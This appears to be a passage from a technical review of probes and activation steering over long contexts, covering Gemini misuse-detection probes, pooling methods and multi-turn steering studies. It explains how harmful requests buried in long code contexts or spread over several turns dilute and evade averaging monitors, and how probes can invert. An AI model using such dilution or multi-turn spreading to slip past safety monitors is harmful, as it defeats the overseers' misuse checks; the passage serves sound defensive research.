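A turn-averaged SAE can process text of any length, because an average has the same size however many tokens go into it. Der and colleagues tried this by treating documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens as single turns. These documents were about 150 times as long as the average training example.

They present two cases from a pool of about 50. For a financial document, the turn-averaged features covered stock advice, investment funds and macroeconomics, while the per-token SAE's list lacked macroeconomics. For a research paper on rendering grass, the turn-averaged features included computer graphics, which the per-token list also lacked, but they also included a less fitting feature for video game tips and lore.

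These cases show that the features can still identify the main subjects of a very long text. This is a fairly easy task, because the subject affects activations throughout the document and averaging preserves that kind of information. We can't tell from two hand-picked examples how often the method succeeds, and Der and colleagues report no reconstruction error for texts of this length.

Each document's average combines activations from the beginning, middle and end of the text. But in a long agent session, the average for a short message near the end would contain only late activations, which may differ much more from those the SAE was trained on.

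## Can probes and steering be relied on throughout a long conversation?

Averaging activations over a long document retains information about its subject but can lose information about a single sentence. This is a serious problem for safety monitors, which may have to find one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless words. Google DeepMind encountered it while developing probes to detect misuse of Gemini. Long conversations also raise a question for steering, because a developer who steers a chatbot's first reply usually wants the effect to last until the fortieth.

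### Why probes trained on short text fail on long input

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes suit this task because the model computes its activations anyway, so running one takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model check the prompt.

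The team trained most of its probes on 3,175 examples, almost all of them short single messages. To test the probes on long prompts, the team surrounded coding requests with the contents of software repositories until the prompts approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The attack versions included a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

A probe can score every token, but a filter needs one score for the whole prompt. Combining the token scores is called pooling, and the simplest method is to average them. A linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 13.7 per cent of the short attacks and 99.1 per cent of the long ones.

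For example, suppose a filter averages the scores of all tokens in a prompt and flags the prompt if the average is above 1.5. A harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 8, and all other tokens score 0. In a 100-token prompt the average is 1.6, so the filter flags it. In a 1,000-token prompt the average is 0.16, and in a 900,000-token prompt it is less than 0.0002. The harmless text lowers the average even though the request's own tokens score as high as before.

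An attention probe, which learns which tokens to give more weight, missed 87.9 per cent of the long attacks. Its weights come from a softmax over the whole prompt, so a huge number of tokens with tiny weights can together outweigh the request, as in the model's own attention heads.

The activations may also change. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a detector that compares new activations with stored ones from short texts. In Qwen3.5-4B, the cosine similarity between the average stored activation and the average new one was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones. Length can't fully explain this, since the medium inputs differed more than the long ones. Still, a threshold that works on short text could easily be wrong after a shift this large.

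### Taking the maximum over short windows

A probe can avoid dilution by using only the highest-scoring token, whose score doesn't fall as the prompt grows. However, a longer prompt has more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time and a million-token prompt 63 per cent of the time.

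A rolling-mean maximum is a compromise. It averages the scores in every window of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

prompt score = maximum over all 10-token windows of (average score in the window)

In the example, the harmful request fills at least one window completely, so the prompt scores 8 at any length. A single stray token with a score of 12 would trigger a filter that used the highest token, but its window averages only 1.2, which is below the threshold. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests uses weighted averages, with ten sets of learned weights. The table gives its results and those of several alternatives, in per cent:

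| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Attention probe, highest token | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 |
| Rolling-mean maximum | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |
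| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 |

The rolling-mean result is good evidence that dilution caused most of the failures. When the harmful request comes first, the causal mask guarantees that its activations are the same as in a short prompt, so only the pooling can fail. When it comes last, the preceding code could have changed its activations. But if the three placements were about equally common, a miss rate of 3 per cent means that the probe also caught most requests that followed hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, so its direction evidently still separated harmful requests from harmless text there.

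Multi-turn attacks are harder to detect. They start out harmless or ambiguous and become malicious over several turns, so there may be no single passage that reveals the intent. The rolling-mean probe missed about a quarter of them, but its training data included only 41 such conversations, so the misses may be due as much to a lack of examples as to the probe's design. The highest-token method missed very few, but it flagged 70 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

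Other studies suggest that the best way to pool depends on how the evidence is spread out. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that taking maxima detected hallucinations in long answers better than averaging did. For Mistral-Nemo, the advantage grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, although the prompts and the proportion of errors also changed. Learned weights do not always improve results. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an attention probe did worse than simple averaging, especially on longer replies in one dataset. When harmful passages are rare in the training data, the probe has few examples to learn from.

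A probe that monitors a model as it writes is also unreliable if it reads one token at a time. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), such readings changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A running average is smoother, but each new token changes it less as the text grows. Keeping the highest value so far of each number in the activation gave a steadier signal. The Gemini probes avoid this problem only because they check the user's input, not the model's reply.

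### Long training data or a better design?

Training on long prompts can also reduce dilution. An attention probe trained this way had a test error of 2.38 per cent, but training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for million-token prompts do not fit in the training hardware's memory. Several designs trained only on short prompts did almost as well. One with an error of 2.53 per cent came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The rolling-mean probe had an error of 2.64 per cent. A version that used the highest-scoring token instead of the highest-scoring window reached 2.50 per cent, but its results varied more between training runs.

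These figures are averages over nine test sets, weighted so that false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as missed attacks. A figure of about 2.5 per cent is therefore not the share of prompts that a probe misjudges. The overall figures also don't show that the AlphaEvolve probe missed 4.8 per cent of long attacks, compared with 1.3 per cent for the probe trained on long prompts.

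The AlphaEvolve search used short training examples but also some long prompts to decide which designs to keep, so its result, too, doesn't come from short text alone. The rolling-mean probe is therefore better evidence that a good design can replace long training data. For a developer who retrains probes often, avoiding a 22-fold cost may be worth a few more missed attacks. All these results are for one kind of misuse, with long contexts made mostly of code.

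### Steering over ten and twenty turns

The most direct tests of steering over many turns appeared in 2026. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small add-on network that takes a text instruction, such as a concept to bring into every reply, and adjusts the model's activations at each token. The researchers ran ten-turn conversations in which each turn was a new, unrelated request. Judge models rated how clearly each reply expressed the concept on a scale from 0 to 2.

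The two main baselines were an ordinary prompt in the first user message and a LoRA (a small set of extra weights trained for the same purpose) that received the concept at the start of its first reply. In the first turn, DIAL scored 1.55, the prompt 1.44 and the LoRA 1.62. By turn 10, DIAL had fallen to 0.69, the prompt to 0.20 and the LoRA to 0.14, the last two both close to the 0.16 of a model with no steering.

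DIAL had learned only from single-turn replies. When the researchers put one to four turns of unrelated conversation before half of its training requests, most of the effect returned. An overall score that also covers fluency and relevance stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 without this training. Compute rose about threefold, from 4.06 to 12.0 GPU-hours. This was far less than the 22-fold increase for Gemini's probes because the added turns were short.

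The LoRA still performed poorly after the same training, scoring 0.12 overall at turn 10. Its input mentioned the concept only once, nine turns earlier, while DIAL received the concept again at every token. Repeating the instruction in every turn helped all the methods. With this repetition, the prompt alone scored 1.27 for the concept at turn 10, and the prompt combined with DIAL scored 1.62.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a longer test, with 30 conversations of 20 turns per method in Qwen3-8B. A reply counted as a success if a judge found the concept at least somewhat present and the text at least somewhat fluent. The paper's own method starts with an ordinary steering vector and removes the parts that the target concept shares with other concepts. The table gives the percentage of replies that met each condition, averaged over the first three turns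 and then the last three:

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered vector | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Standard vector | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |

Only the system prompt faded, although the combined column suggests that all three methods did. With the standard vector, the model expressed the concept as often at the end as at the beginning, but its text collapsed into repetition. A stronger vector would probably have made the repetition worse. The standard vector was also a weak baseline, since barely a third of its early replies succeeded.

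Prompts do not all lose their influence at the same rate. The system prompt here retained its influence much better than the prompt in the DIAL test. The two tests used different models, but the prompts also differed in role and content. The system prompt explicitly applied to all responses, and the later questions followed from the earlier ones. The DIAL prompt was in the first user message, and unrelated requests came after it.

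Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested steering against opposing system prompts. In 5-turn conversations, they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty while the system prompt told it to hide a mistake it had made. In 10-turn conversations, they steered it towards compassion while the system prompt told it to be dismissive towards a distressed user.

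One study compared adding a fixed vector to every token with two methods that change only tokens whose projection is below a threshold. If the threshold is 2 and two tokens have projections of 0.5 and 3, adding a fixed 3 raises them to 3.5 and 6. Both threshold methods leave the second token unchanged. One moves the first token to a set target, and the other reflects it across the threshold, which also gives 3.5. Activation capping, which is used against persona drift, similarly changes only activations that are too low.

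All three methods kept the model honest or compassionate to the end. The fixed vector caused the most repetition, and it made the model's text less coherent over the compassion conversations. With the mirror method, repetition in the honesty conversations grew about as much as it did in an unsteered model with an honest system prompt. Selective steering therefore seems to do less damage over several turns, although ten turns is short for an agent.

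### Why does steering fade or break down?

Steered replies become part of the context for the next turn. If a reply repeats itself, attention heads that continue earlier patterns can make the next reply more repetitive, and the repetition may keep growing even if the steering stays the same.

Cached activations could have a similar effect. The cache includes keys and values computed for earlier tokens while steering was on. Later tokens attend to these altered values and also receive the steering vector themselves, so a fixed vector may have a growing effect. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* links the collapse of the standard vector to repetition under this kind of caching. But the replies and the cached activations both carried over from turn to turn, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Recomputing the activations for the old replies without steering before each new turn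 would separate the two.

Steering doesn't always break down over long outputs. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer to stop them expressing doubt, and each altered activation stayed in the cache. The steering removed 99 to 100 per cent of detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition fell. This may have worked because most tokens received no steering, or because the test covered only single answers, with no new user messages to change the model's behaviour.

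The quality of the vector may also matter. In a separate test, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* took about 90 per cent of the examples for a concept from one topic. The unfiltered vector then pointed mostly towards that topic (cosine similarity 0.849), while the filtered one was nearly unrelated to it (0.071). A vector that also adds an irrelevant topic to every token for 20 turns could plausibly do more damage than a cleaner one, but the long-conversation experiments did not test this directly.

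Steering likely fades for a different reason, which is that evidence from the conversation competes with it. In the tipping-point formula, steering adds a constant amount while this evidence can keep growing, so the steering may be outweighed without becoming any weaker. In the DIAL test, each new request was a reason to answer normally. DIAL also scored 0.65 lower over turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked alone, so the requests themselves didn't cause the drop. But competing evidence alone doesn't explain why training with unrelated earlier turns restored so much of the effect. DIAL had probably also been making poor adjustments to activations unlike those in its training data.

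The tests of honesty and compassion may underestimate this problem, because the hostile system prompt stayed the same while each honest or compassionate reply added another example of the behaviour the researchers wanted. *Memory Inception* (2026) describes a harder test, which first fills the context with assistant replies in the opposite style, so that the history works against the steering.

Models can also recover from steering while it is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics. In 3.8 per cent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. Disabling 26 sparse autoencoder features reduced the rate of repeated attempts at an answer by a quarter, so these features seem to contribute to the recovery. Explicit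 recovery is rare, but the effect could counteract helpful as well as harmful steering.

### Has the tool weakened, or has its target changed?

In all these cases, the probe or steering vector still works in the right direction, even if its effect is too small or it makes the text worse. The same remedies don't apply to a factuality probe that inverts during a conversation and starts scoring false statements as more factual than true ones.

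When a steered behaviour disappears during a conversation, increasing the steering strength can restore it if the effect has weakened, but makes the problem worse if the effect has reversed. Suppose one unit of steering raises the log-odds of the behaviour by 1 at the start of the conversation. If one unit later raises them by only 0.25, four units restore the original effect, provided that the text stays fluent. If one unit instead lowers them by 0.5, four units lower them by 2.

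Probes can be checked in a similar way, by measuring their AUROC on independently labelled examples from late in a conversation. If the AUROC has fallen towards 0.5, the probe has weakened, and if it is below 0.5, the probe has inverted. If the AUROC is unchanged but the filter makes more mistakes, a new threshold is probably enough. The examples have to concern the subject of the conversation, since a probe can invert on that subject and still classify general questions correctly.

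Better pooling, repeated instructions and steering at every token help when a signal is weak or diluted, but not when the meaning of the probe or steering direction has changed. If a probe's readings are inverted, taking the maximum of their rolling mean would select the passage with the strongest wrong reading. With the same inversion, threshold-based steering would push the tokens that were already right and leave the wrong ones alone.

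Training on long contexts can help with both problems only if those contexts include the kind of change that causes the inversion. Software repositories and unrelated earlier turns make a prompt longer without giving the assistant a new role or new claims to defend. Even relevant examples may not be enough, since training on opposite-day questions did not stop Gemma's factuality direction from inverting in other conversations.

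A second monitor that reads the text doesn't depend on the probe's direction keeping its meaning. Kramár and colleagues sent the roughly 8 per cent of prompts on which their probe was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination had a lower estimated error than either alone. But an inverted probe can be wrong with high confidence, and this system would never send those cases for a second check. Sending a random sample of the confident cases as well would give the second monitor a chance to catch these errors.
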